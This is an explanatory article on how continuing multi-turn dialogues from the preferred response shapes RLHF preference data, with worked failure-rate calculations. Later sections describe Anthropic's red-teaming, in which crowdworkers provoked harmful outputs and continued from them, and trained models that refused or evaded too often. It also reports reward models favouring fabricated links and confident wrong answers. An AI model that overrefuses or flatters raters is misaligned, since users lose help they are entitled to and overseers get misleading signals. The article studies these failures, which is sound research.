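# How continuing a dialogue with the preferred response shapes human preference data

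## How preferences are collected turn by turn

Human preference data show which response people preferred when a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offered them two or more. Developers use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a *preference model*, also called a reward model, on the data to score how much people would like a given response. The chatbot then writes responses, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards responses that score well. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

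When a rater (the person comparing responses) sees a single question with two answers, the task ends once they pick one. But people talk to chatbots over several turns, so developers also want comparisons for later responses, such as the third or fifth, and these require a conversation to continue from. A *continuation rule* determines which of the *candidate responses* shown to the rater becomes part of that conversation. Usually the response the rater picked stays and the other is dropped, so each choice both labels a comparison and determines the conversation on which the next comparison is based.

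### The loop at Anthropic

A detailed account of the procedure comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Their raters were crowdworkers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance platform Upwork. Each turn went like this:

1. The rater types a message, asking for help with any task that text can carry.
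2. The interface shows two candidate responses, from the same model or from two different ones.
3. The rater picks the more helpful and honest response and indicates how strong the preference is.
4. The picked response joins the conversation, and the rater writes the next message in reply to it.

Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. A conversation typically produced about four, which implies roughly 30,000 conversations. They also ran a harmlessness task, in which raters picked the more harmful response. Early on, about 20 prolific workers produced about 80 percent of the data, so a small group wrote the questions, picked the answers and steered the dialogue in most conversations. Anthropic judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were.

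The *sampling model*, meaning the model that writes the candidates, also changed during the project. In the last phase, Anthropic replaced its models roughly every week and often ran several at once. When the two candidates at each turn come from different models, the conversation can mix answers from both, so that one model has to continue from an answer the other wrote.

### What a record contains

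Each comparison becomes a record with three parts. The *context* is everything the rater and chatbot said before the responses being compared. The *chosen response* is the candidate the rater picked, and the *rejected response* is the one the rater did not pick.

Take an invented conversation about a houseplant. M stands for the rater's messages, C for chosen responses and R for rejected ones.

| Record | Context | Chosen | Rejected |
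|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 (my basil keeps wilting) | C1: asks how often it gets water and whether the pot drains | R1: advises watering it twice a day |
| 2 | M1, C1, M2 (every morning, and the pot has no holes) | C2: suspects soaked roots and suggests a pot with holes | R2: suggests a sunnier window |
| 3 | M1, C1, M2, C2, M3 (which soil should I buy?) | C3: names a mix that drains well | R3: gives a long history of potting soil |
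| 4 | M1, C1, M2, C2, M3, C3, M4 (do I cut off the yellow leaves?) | C4: says yes and explains where to cut | R4: declines to answer without a photograph |

Each turn adds two messages to the context, and every assistant response in it is one the rater chose. R1, the bad advice about watering, appears only in record 1. No record shows how the rater would have replied to it, or how a model should respond to someone who followed the advice and now has a dead plant.

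As Lambert points out, however, a chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes all of them are wrong. Anthropic instructed raters to press a button near the middle of the scale if both responses had serious problems, and Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest available. So a turn with two bad candidates would often leave no record of its own. The conversation presumably still continued from one of them, and that response became part of the context in every later record from that conversation. A context that already contains a bad assistant response is a *failure state*. The loop makes failure states less common but does not rule them out.

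### How a preference model learns from the records

The standard method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score that the preference model gives to response y in context x. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B in context x) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

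If the two scores are equal, the probability that the rater chooses A is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and to about 88 percent if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one point, so a record that the preference model currently gets wrong has more influence on the next adjustment.

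Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. Since both candidates in a record share a context, the record contains no direct information about whether that context is better or worse for a conversation to be in than another. In the houseplant example, record 1 lowers the score of R1 relative to C1 but contains no information about how much trouble R1 would have caused two turns later.

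Developers commonly make each turn a separate training example, and Lambert warns that this can bias the data if done without care. The risk arises because records from the same conversation are far from independent observations. In the houseplant conversation, M1 and C1 each appear in all four records, with C1 appearing once as a candidate and three times as context.

Bai and colleagues checked whether the accuracy of their preference models depends on the turn. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation, and their accuracy was nearly constant across later exchanges. This is reassuring about long conversations of the kind they collected, but the held-out conversations came from the same collection loop, so the result is weak evidence about contexts that the loop leaves out.

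Bai and colleagues reused the contexts for reinforcement learning. They took prompts from the comparison data, where a prompt is the whole conversation up to the point at which a response is due. The chatbot wrote a new response to each prompt, and the preference model's score for that response was the reward. They used 137,000 of these prompts, a little over a quarter of the total, together with 369,000 that a large language model had written after seeing about ten good human queries. The collected conversations had continued only from the responses raters chose, so they gave the final model that goes to users no training in continuing from a response that a rater had passed over.

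### Why raters continue from the response they picked

Continuing from the preferred response is a practical choice, because a live user needs some answer and few people would want to continue from one they just judged worse. This is especially true when the rater has a real task. Someone who wants an email rewritten, for example, will build on the better draft. The same applies to consumer products that occasionally show two answers and ask for a preference, since the user expects to continue with the one they clicked.

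Continuing with only the preferred response also saves the rater work. The rater reads a single transcript, and each choice sets the context for the next comparison. Continuing from both responses would mean writing two different follow-ups and judging both.

Lambert notes that multi-turn collection is "not really practical" if the person who writes the messages cannot also label the responses, because the conversation has to continue in real time. He also mentions an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who compares the responses should be the one who wrote the prompt, given the risk of sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of agreeing with or flattering its user). Because the conversation usually continues from the preferred response, a rater who likes flattery and chooses the flattering response then writes the next message to a chatbot that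 has already flattered them.

### Variants of the rule

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used the same rule at DeepMind with more candidates. Their chatbot, Sparrow, could search the web and quote what it found. Raters saw between two and five options per turn. Of the roughly 50,000 comparisons the team gathered, about 32,400 had four options, typically two with evidence from a search and two without. The dialogue continued with the selected response, and the other candidates were dropped. For training, the team split each four-way choice into three pairs, each comparing the chosen response with one of the others, so a single turn produced three records with the same context and the same winner.

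In Sparrow's collection, unlike Anthropic's, a model wrote the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and raters picked the best of each. Clumsy or confused user messages were therefore less likely to enter the context than if a person had been typing.

In reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues went beyond the collected contexts. They started from a set of questions, human conversations cut off at random points, and model-generated adversarial questions. Sparrow then generated both sides of the dialogue, and each new statement could become part of a later context, up to twelve statements in all. A continued dialogue went back into the pool only if its latest response was valid and scored above a minimum reward, so the preference model, rather than the rater, now filtered out poor responses.

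For Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, Meta had annotators compare two responses at each turn, in conversations that averaged 3.8 turns. For tool use, where the model may search the web or run code before it answers, Meta specified how the dialogue continued. Annotators chose between two assistant messages in the same context, or edited one if both had major problems, and the dialogue continued from the chosen or edited message. This is a stronger filter than Anthropic's original loop, in which a rater given two bad messages had to continue from one of them unedited. Tool results were not filtered, because annotators could not rank or edit them.

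Anthropic also experimented with editing. Late in the project, its Upwork raters could rewrite one of the responses, and Bai and colleagues stored a comparison of the edit with the original. They say this affected less than 10 percent of the data from that phase, but they don't specify which version the conversation continued from.

Lambert writes that when raters give a preference on every response, "the conversation traditionally continues with the 'chosen' answer". He adds that in real-world use a preference normally covers only the final response of a conversation, in which case there are no later turns for the choice to affect.

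Newer datasets show that per-turn preferences and the usual continuation rule do not have to go together:

- For the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism* introduced, annotators picked a preferred response in each turn and explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) also deliberately made the candidates differ from one another, so each pick had more to decide between.
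- In *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, people also judged every turn, but an automated workflow had built the conversations from seed questions. No live user needed an answer.
- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cuts the link between choice and context altogether. Models filled in the earlier assistant turns, and three to five independent annotators per sample compared only the last one.

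In the HelpSteer3 procedure, a rater's choice only labels a comparison and does not affect how the conversation continues. However, because the earlier responses are newly generated, a follow-up message may fit them less well than a live user's reply would. Among other public collections, PRISM gathered ratings from participants in live conversations, and OpenAssistant kept several replies to the same message.

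How the leading laboratories collect preference data today is mostly unknown. Lambert calls this collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that frontier laboratories treat such data as a competitive advantage. The claim that dialogues usually continue from the chosen response is plausible, but it rests on a few papers, most of them several years old, and on the word of a well-placed practitioner. An outsider cannot check whether the developer of a given chatbot continues from the chosen response, lets raters edit it first, or mixes several rules.

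### Selection and path dependence

Continuing from the chosen response has two effects on the data, and they are easy to run together.

If raters can tell better from worse at all, *selection* makes the responses in later contexts better on average than those the sampling model writes. Bai and colleagues noticed this, writing that their helpfulness data tends to move conversations "in a more beneficial direction".

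*Path dependence* means that an early choice determines which later comparisons are possible. If the rater with the wilting basil had picked R1, the next message would not have been about a pot without holes, and three other records would have replaced records 2, 3 and 4. If every response led to another turn with two new candidates, four turns would contain 15 possible comparisons (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), of which the loop collects four.

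If a coin flip decides which candidate response continues the conversation, selection disappears, because good and bad responses enter the context as often as the sampling model writes them. Path dependence is unchanged, because the coin flip still keeps one *branch*, or way for the conversation to go on, and drops the other. Removing path dependence requires following both branches.

Disagreement among raters has a similar effect to a coin flip. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Glaese and colleagues found 67 percent agreement on the best of three responses, excluding ties. So in many turns, another rater would have continued the conversation with a different response. Noisier choices select less strongly for quality, but later turns still depend just as much on which response was chosen.

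More data also affects the two differently. Across many conversations about similar problems, different raters will choose different responses, so some of what one conversation missed will appear in another. Selection does not average out in this way, because each new conversation is skewed in the same direction.

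## How picking the better response changes later contexts

Selection shifts every conversation towards responses that raters like. The size of the shift depends on how well raters choose, how much the candidates differ and how many turns have passed. The calculation starts with a single turn, in which the sampling model writes two candidate responses independently and the rater picks one.

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the sampling model writes response y in context x. Write w(y) for the average chance that y would beat another response drawn from the same model in the same context. Response y can enter the conversation by coming up on the left of the screen and beating the response on the right, which has probability p(y | x) · w(y). It can also come up on the right and beat the response on the left, with the same probability. Adding the two gives the distribution of responses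 that enter the context:

q(y | x) = 2 · p(y | x) · w(y)

Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so w averages one half over the responses the model might write, and q sums to 1. A response that wins half the time keeps its original probability, and no response can become more than twice as likely. A response that wins 75 percent of the time becomes 1.5 times as likely, and one that wins 10 percent of the time becomes a fifth as likely.

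*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), a study of image generators retrained on the pictures users picked, gives a general form of the same formula. With K candidates, the multiplier lies between 0 and K. The paper also proves that the guaranteed gain from a round of picking grows with the variance in quality among the samples. Selection therefore has little effect when the candidates are nearly identical, and more when a developer deliberately makes them differ, as the Community Alignment team did.

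### Failures after four turns

Suppose 10 percent of the sampling model's responses are bad enough to put the conversation in a failure state. A rater is about to compare candidates for the fifth assistant turn, so the context contains four earlier assistant responses. Assume for now that the failure rate is the same at every turn and that turns are independent.

If the model wrote only one response per turn, and each had a 90 percent chance of being sound, all four responses in a context would be sound with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. About 34 percent of contexts would therefore contain at least one failure.

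If the model writes two independent candidates and a perfect rater picks a sound one whenever possible, a failure enters the context only when both candidates fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Over four turns, the share of contexts with a failure drops to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent.

Real raters make mistakes, and these matter most in mixed pairs, where exactly one candidate fails. Mixed pairs come up 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the rater picks the failing response in 20 percent of them, the failure rate per turn is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.046, and 17 percent of contexts contain a failure. With f for the model's failure rate and e for the rater's error rate in mixed pairs, the general formula is

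failure rate per turn = f² + 2e · f(1 − f)

A rater who flips a coin has e = 0.5, so the failure rate is f, the same as without selection. A rater who judges four out of five mixed pairs correctly still leaves more than four times as many failure states as a perfect rater. After eight assistant turns, the share of failure states is 57 percent with single draws, 31 percent with the rater who is right four times out of five, and 7.7 percent with the perfect rater.

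The assumption that turns are independent is the least realistic. A model that has misread a request often builds on the misreading, so one failure makes the next more likely. This doesn't change the figures of 34, 17 and 3.9 percent, provided that 10 percent is the failure rate in contexts with no earlier failure, because the figures measure how many contexts contain at least one failure, and failures after the first don't affect that.

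Failures accumulate more often when one failure makes others more likely. Suppose the failure rate rises from 10 to 30 percent once a conversation contains a failure. With single draws, 14 percent of contexts then contain two or more failures, compared with 5.2 percent if the rate stays at 10 percent. With two candidates and a perfect rater, the share rises from 0.06 to 0.5 percent. Continuing with the preferred response is therefore especially good at removing conversations in which one error leads to several others, because it usually prevents the first error.

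### Failures that both candidates share

The 3.9 percent figure relies on the two candidates failing independently. This is plausible for slips such as a dropped digit in a sum, which a second attempt would probably avoid, but unlikely for errors caused by a gap in the model's ability. If a model nearly always answers a question about wilting basil with advice to water it more, the rater will usually see that advice twice and have nothing better to pick.

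Differences between questions produce this kind of correlation even though the model draws each response separately. Imagine that the sampling model always fails on one question in 19 and fails 5 percent of the time on all the others. Its overall failure rate is still 10 percent, but the failures of two candidates for the same question now have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that both fail is

f² + 0.5 · f(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

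Under a perfect rater, the share of contexts with a failure rises from 3.9 to 20 percent. Questions that the model always gets wrong account for 53 percent of its failures before selection and 96 percent after. This is because the perfect rater cuts chance errors on the other questions from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but can't avoid an error when every response is wrong.

A correlation of 0.5 is within the range that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran most of their models 64 times on each question from two benchmarks and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in success that comes from the question rather than from chance differences between runs. It equals the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same question. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several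 documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use. In the example, a correlation of 0.30 would leave 14 percent of contexts with a failure, and a correlation of 0.77 would leave 28 percent.

On GAIA, the more capable model was also more consistent. The correlation was 0.56 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.77 for its successor GPT-5 on the easiest level, and 0.30 and 0.63 on the hardest. If this carries over to chat, more capable sampling models will fail less often, but picking the better response will remove a smaller fraction of their failures. This evidence is indirect because the tasks were difficult and had short, checkable answers, and because Mustahsan and colleagues counted timed-out runs as failures.

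Taking the two candidates from different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Anthropic often took its candidates from two different models, but it had developed both models itself.

When a developer replaces human raters with a language model, the model can also repeat its errors each time it judges the same item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when a model judged the same item ten times, the correlations between its judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 among items with the same correct verdict. Ten such judgements carried about as much information as one or two independent ones. Asking the same model to judge again is therefore a poor way to catch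 a bad choice before it enters the context.

### Failures that raters miss or like

Selection acts only on what raters notice. The rater in the example who picks the failing response in 20 percent of mixed pairs might, for instance, miss the problem in 40 percent of turns and choose at random in those turns. Selection then reduces the failures this rater recognises from 6 percent of responses to 0.6 percent, but leaves the unrecognised ones at 4 percent. The unrecognised share of failures therefore rises from 40 percent in the sampling model's responses to 87 percent in the context.

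A rater who misses an error will not object to it in the next message. In most of the failure states that remain in the data, the user therefore carries on as if nothing were wrong, rather than objecting and leaving the assistant to recover.

The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests that raters make such mistakes fairly often, but the figure should be read with caution. Bai and colleagues, who had never filtered workers by agreement, called it poor compared with similar projects. It rests on about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

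The 63 percent agreement between crowdworkers and researchers doesn't directly measure the crowdworkers' accuracy. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37 percent of the time, and the same error rate in mixed pairs would leave a failure in 27 percent of contexts. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each would pick the better response about 75 percent of the time, and 20 percent of contexts would contain a failure. Even 20 percent may be too high, since many disagreements presumably involve two acceptable answers, and choosing either one adds no failure to the context.

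Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They generated pairs of long factual answers, planted errors in one answer of each pair, and had three people judge every pair. Annotators called 18 percent of pairs ties. When they had a preference, they picked the answer without planted errors 77 percent of the time. Using their 23 percent error rate in the worked example gives 19 percent of contexts with a failure, or 22 percent if ties count as coin flips, since the conversation has to continue from one of the answers. Long factual answers are hard to check, so this error rate is probably near the high end for everyday chat, though not for technical subjects. The 20 percent error rate in the example is realistic for failures of this kind.

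Raters not only miss some failures but prefer responses that contain them. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that crowdworkers "often prefer responses that include non-functional URLs", and remark that a made-up link is probably among the simplest lies to debunk. Anyone can test a link by clicking it, so raters are even more likely to miss errors that take expertise to find.

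If raters pick the failing response in 60 percent of pairs where only one response fails, 39 percent of contexts contain a failure, compared with 34 percent when the model writes a single response per turn. So when raters tend to prefer a failure, continuing with the preferred response makes the context worse than no selection would. The extreme case is a rater who deliberately picks the more harmful response, as in Anthropic's harmlessness task.

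Later studies of citations disagree about how general this is. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of human votes on chatbots that search the web, found that users favour responses with more citations and credit irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones (estimated effects on preference of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. By contrast, the human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and on one dataset of research questions they penalised citations that did not match the text. Raters can evidently notice bad sourcing in some settings. Whether selection removes or favours it depends on the task, the instructions and how much time raters have to check.

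### How far the contexts move overall

Selection changes more than the failure rate, because it also favours whatever else raters like, such as a certain tone or length. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the whole shift. It is the average of log(q/p) over the selected responses, where p and q are a response's probabilities before and after selection. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

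For the best of n independent responses, researchers have long used the formula

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the responses the model might write are ranked from worst to best, each has a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The better of two draws has density 2u, so it is rarely near the bottom. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is the average of log(2u) under this density, which is log 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats per turn.

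Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The true divergence is lower when the model has a real chance of writing the same response twice, because picking between two identical responses changes nothing. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence for n = 2 is 0.131, while the formula gives 0.193. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, each of which has a tiny probability, if the rater ranks every response consistently.

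Rater mistakes lower the divergence further. A rater who can rank any two responses but picks the worse one 20 percent of the time shifts the distribution by about 0.062 nats per turn, which is about a third of the bound.

The divergences add up over several turns because the log probability of a conversation is the sum of the log probabilities of its messages. The user's messages add nothing, as long as the user would write the same way in the same context under either procedure. Four turns therefore give at most 4 × 0.193 = 0.77 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved a bound with the same structure for blockwise sampling, which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes as a way to generate a single response. The model drafts several continuations of fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score from a scoring function, and continues from there. In a conversation, a turn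 replaces the block and a rater replaces the scoring function.

A total divergence of 0.77 nats is modest. An average conversation from the loop is about twice as likely under the loop as under single draws, and no conversation can be more than 16 times as likely (2⁴). But the divergence can be small even when the loss of rare contexts is severe. If the loop removed every failure from a model that fails 10 percent of the time, it would add only 0.105 nats per turn, because the divergence averages only over the responses that remain. Someone who checked only the divergence could conclude that the collected contexts closely resemble the model's own, even though an important kind had disappeared.

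The bound also fails when the candidates come from different models. Suppose one candidate always comes from model A and the other from model B, and raters always prefer A's. The context then contains only A's responses, whereas picking at random would add B's response half the time. If the two models never write the same response, the divergence is log 2, more than three times the bound for two draws from one source.

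In Anthropic's project, some of the selection happened before the rater saw any responses. For 52,000 of the 118,000 or so helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses, usually 16, and a preference model selects which ones to show the rater. Choosing the best of 16 can shift the responses away from the underlying model's by up to 1.84 nats per turn, so this step could change the context much more than the rater's choice between two. The preference model was trained on crowdworkers' earlier choices, so it presumably had some of the same blind spots. A later preference model trained on such choices scored a polished but wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues note that Anthropic's own researchers wrote the wrong answer, and that the model had been trained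 only on machine-written responses.

### Four candidates and edited responses

With four independent candidates, the divergence bound rises to log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats per turn, and a response can become up to four times as likely. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner would beat a new response from the same model at most two thirds of the time with two candidates and at most 80 percent of the time with four.

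These figures are only a rough guide for Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues mixed candidates with and without search evidence, so the four candidates did not come from a single distribution. The rater's pick also decided whether the later context contained quoted evidence. Raters selected the user's messages too, so each exchange involved two rounds of selection.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, mixes the two designs. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants first rated responses from up to four models, and the highest-rated model then wrote two candidates at every later turn. Participants could not switch to another model, so a weakness that did not show in the winning model's first answer could recur for the rest of the conversation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) stores the text and score of every candidate, so researchers can measure how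 much higher participants rated the responses they chose than the ones they rejected.

Editing can change the context more than selection can, because the edited response may be one that the sampling model would almost never have written. Bounds based on the number of candidates don't apply to editing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta encouraged annotators to improve the response they had just chosen, either by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some of its records therefore rank three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

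The table applies these variants to the worked example and shows the share of contexts with at least one failure after four assistant turns. The rows with shared failures use the model that always fails on one question in 19. A "fallible rater" does not recognise the problem in 40 percent of turns and picks at random in those turns. In the last column, the rater also repairs every failure they recognise in the chosen response.

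| Conditions | One response | Best of two | Best of four | Best of two, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rater, independent failures | 34% | 3.9% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Fallible rater, independent failures | 34% | 17% | 15% | 15% |
| Perfect rater, shared failures | 34% | 20% | 19% | 0% |
| Fallible rater, shared failures | 34% | 26% | 26% | 15% |

Doubling the number of candidates nearly eliminates independent failures that the rater can see, but barely helps with other failures. How much it helps with shared failures depends on how they are distributed across questions. If the model's failure rate varied smoothly across questions, instead of each question being either hopeless or easy, picking the best of four with a perfect rater would leave 11 percent rather than 19, at the same correlation of 0.5.

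Editing removes failures that all the candidates share, since the rater no longer needs a sound candidate to choose. With the fallible rater, the failure rate cannot fall below 15 percent, however many candidates there are, because this rater does not recognise the remaining failures. Lowering it further would require better checking, such as raters with expertise in the subject or tools that test links or run code.

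## What happened when raters picked the worse response instead

Anthropic's 2022 work contains something close to a natural experiment on the continuation rule, because its two datasets used opposite rules. Helpfulness conversations continued from the better response, while harmlessness conversations, in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave (*red-teaming*), continued from the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues describe the helpfulness conversations as going "up" in desirability and the red-teaming conversations as going "down".

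The base set contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Both parts came from the same sampling model, so a change of model can't explain differences between them. Anthropic later added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming.

In the red-teaming task, raters chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued with it. The preference model learned to score that response lower than the one the rater passed over, so from the second turn on, the assistant's previous responses in the context are all ones that training discourages.

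### How quickly failures build up

In the worked example, the failure rate is 10 percent. If the rater picks a failing response whenever one is available, a turn adds no failure to the context only when both candidates are sound. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19 percent of turns add a failure. After four turns, 1 − 0.81⁴, or 57 percent, of contexts contain at least one. The table shows this share at each assistant turn, and its second and fourth columns assume a perfect rater.

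| Turn being compared | Better response continues | Model writes one response | Worse response continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 19% | 34% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 34% | 57% |

If a rater misjudged 20 percent of mixed pairs, the 57 percent would fall to 49 percent. The figure is 17 percent when the same rater tries to pick the better response.

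*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's red-teaming in more detail, using the same rule. It says that asking people to pick the more harmful of two responses doubles the number of chances to catch harmful behaviour in each attempt and produces labelled pairs for training a preference model. Neither reason requires the conversation to continue from the harmful response. Bai and colleagues explain that they continued from it because they wanted people to be able to "fully trick and exploit models", which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour.

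The 57 percent is an illustration. The closest measured figure is about 35 percent, the share of attacks that crowdworkers rated as successful in a study by Ganguli and colleagues. The study collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, who rated their own success at the end of each conversation. In the worked example, a failure rate of about 5 percent per response would produce that result over four turns. Most attacks lasted one to four turns, and the rate would have to be higher for shorter conversations. The 35 percent figure is rough because it includes attacks on models with safety training and because people often disagreed about what counted as a success. When Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

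### From exaggerated responses to a missing skill

Bai and colleagues criticized the rule after working backwards from a fault in their trained models. Earlier in the project, many of these models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared the preference model's scores for a trained model's responses with those for responses in the comparison data. On red-teaming prompts, the trained model's scores were at the upper end of the range in the data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, they were well within the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

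Bai and colleagues suggest that a reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a red-teaming prompt, which would help explain this imbalance. To refuse, a model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, because if refusal counts as the least harmful response, there is little left to improve.

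The researchers thought a better response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to persuade the person not to go through with it. They called a model that does this a "hostage negotiator". Suppose a user wants help spreading a false rumour about a colleague. A negotiator might ask what happened, point out what the rumour could do to both of them, and suggest talking to a manager, whereas a refusal would end the matter. If the user replies that the manager is useless, the negotiator needs an answer to that too.

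The continuation rule matters here because negotiation takes several turns. If one candidate makes a promising start and the other drafts the rumour, a red-teamer picks the draft. The conversation then continues with a user who already has the rumour, and nobody writes the user's reply to the promising start or the assistant's next attempt. The comparisons showed the models what to avoid, but Bai and colleagues argue that, beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

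### The partial fix and the recommended one

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This corrected the balance between the two goals but added no examples of negotiation. They still saw traces of the old behaviour. For example, when asked who the most beautiful person is, a later model replied that it was just an AI with no opinion on such matters.

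The later model could also engage, at least sometimes. In one two-turn example, a researcher asked about political ideologies, then suggested that developed nations should use force to "civilize" others. The model disagreed and explained why. Bai and colleagues chose the messages, but they showed the middle-ranked of 17 responses rather than the best.

For future collections, they recommend that raters mainly choose responses that move the conversation in a more beneficial direction. Raters would still write provocative messages but would pick the best response and continue from it. The comparisons would then include messages that push back against a good response, along with candidate replies to those messages.

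In early trials of this approach, crowdworkers occasionally found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke a harmful one. Bai and colleagues say this often led to errors in the data. The confusion is understandable, since a rater who has just provoked a harmful response must choose the less harmful one and continue from there. Choosing the harmful response by mistake labels it as better and also adds it to the context. Bai and colleagues concluded that raters would need clearer instructions.

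### Whether the continuation rule was to blame

The diagnosis is plausible, but the datasets differ in several ways besides the rule. People asked for help in one and tried to provoke harm in the other, and provocation itself raises the failure rate. If 30 percent of responses failed instead of 10 percent, 31 percent of contexts would contain a failure after four turns, even if the rater always picked the better response. The raters also differed, as Anthropic regularly sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers, while a second, less regular group mainly did red-teaming.

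The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets also used different standards for a better response. A flat refusal usually loses on helpfulness but wins on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on only one of the datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other. Conflicting standards would produce this result whichever response was used to continue the dialogue.

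The first turn can help separate these explanations because its context contains only the rater's message and is the same under either rule. At about four comparisons per conversation, roughly a quarter of the red-teaming data comes from first turns, where the rule could not have affected the context. The later model's evasive answer about beauty was a response to a first message. A standard that rewards refusal explains this evasiveness more easily than the continuation rule does, although habits learned from later turns could also carry over.

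Another symptom fits the rule better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that after an objectionable request, Anthropic's earlier assistant could give evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. Possible causes include a lack of good examples from later turns and a model's tendency to continue in the style of its previous responses.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues write that the evasiveness was ultimately due to crowdworkers rewarding it. They mention only in a footnote that the continuation rule may also have contributed.

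Opposite rules might also have had a side effect that the diagnosis does not cover. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference models trained on both datasets may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Under opposite rules, a bad assistant response in the context is a strong clue that the conversation comes from red-teaming, where refusals score well. The preference model might then give refusals higher scores after any bad response, even when an ordinary user only needs a mistake corrected. This is a conjecture, and the user's messages alone are probably enough to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

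A cleaner test would keep the red-teamers, labelling instructions and sampling model the same, randomly assign each conversation to continue from either the more harmful or the less harmful candidate, and train a separate model on each group of conversations. Bai and colleagues report no such comparison, so their evidence shows that the red-teaming procedure as a whole taught models to refuse too often, but not how much the continuation rule contributed.

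### Failure states without good responses

The red-teaming data contain many of the failure states that the usual loop removes, but they did not teach recovery well, because a comparison can only teach recovery if one of the candidate responses recovers. A shortage of such contexts is therefore not the only obstacle to learning recovery.

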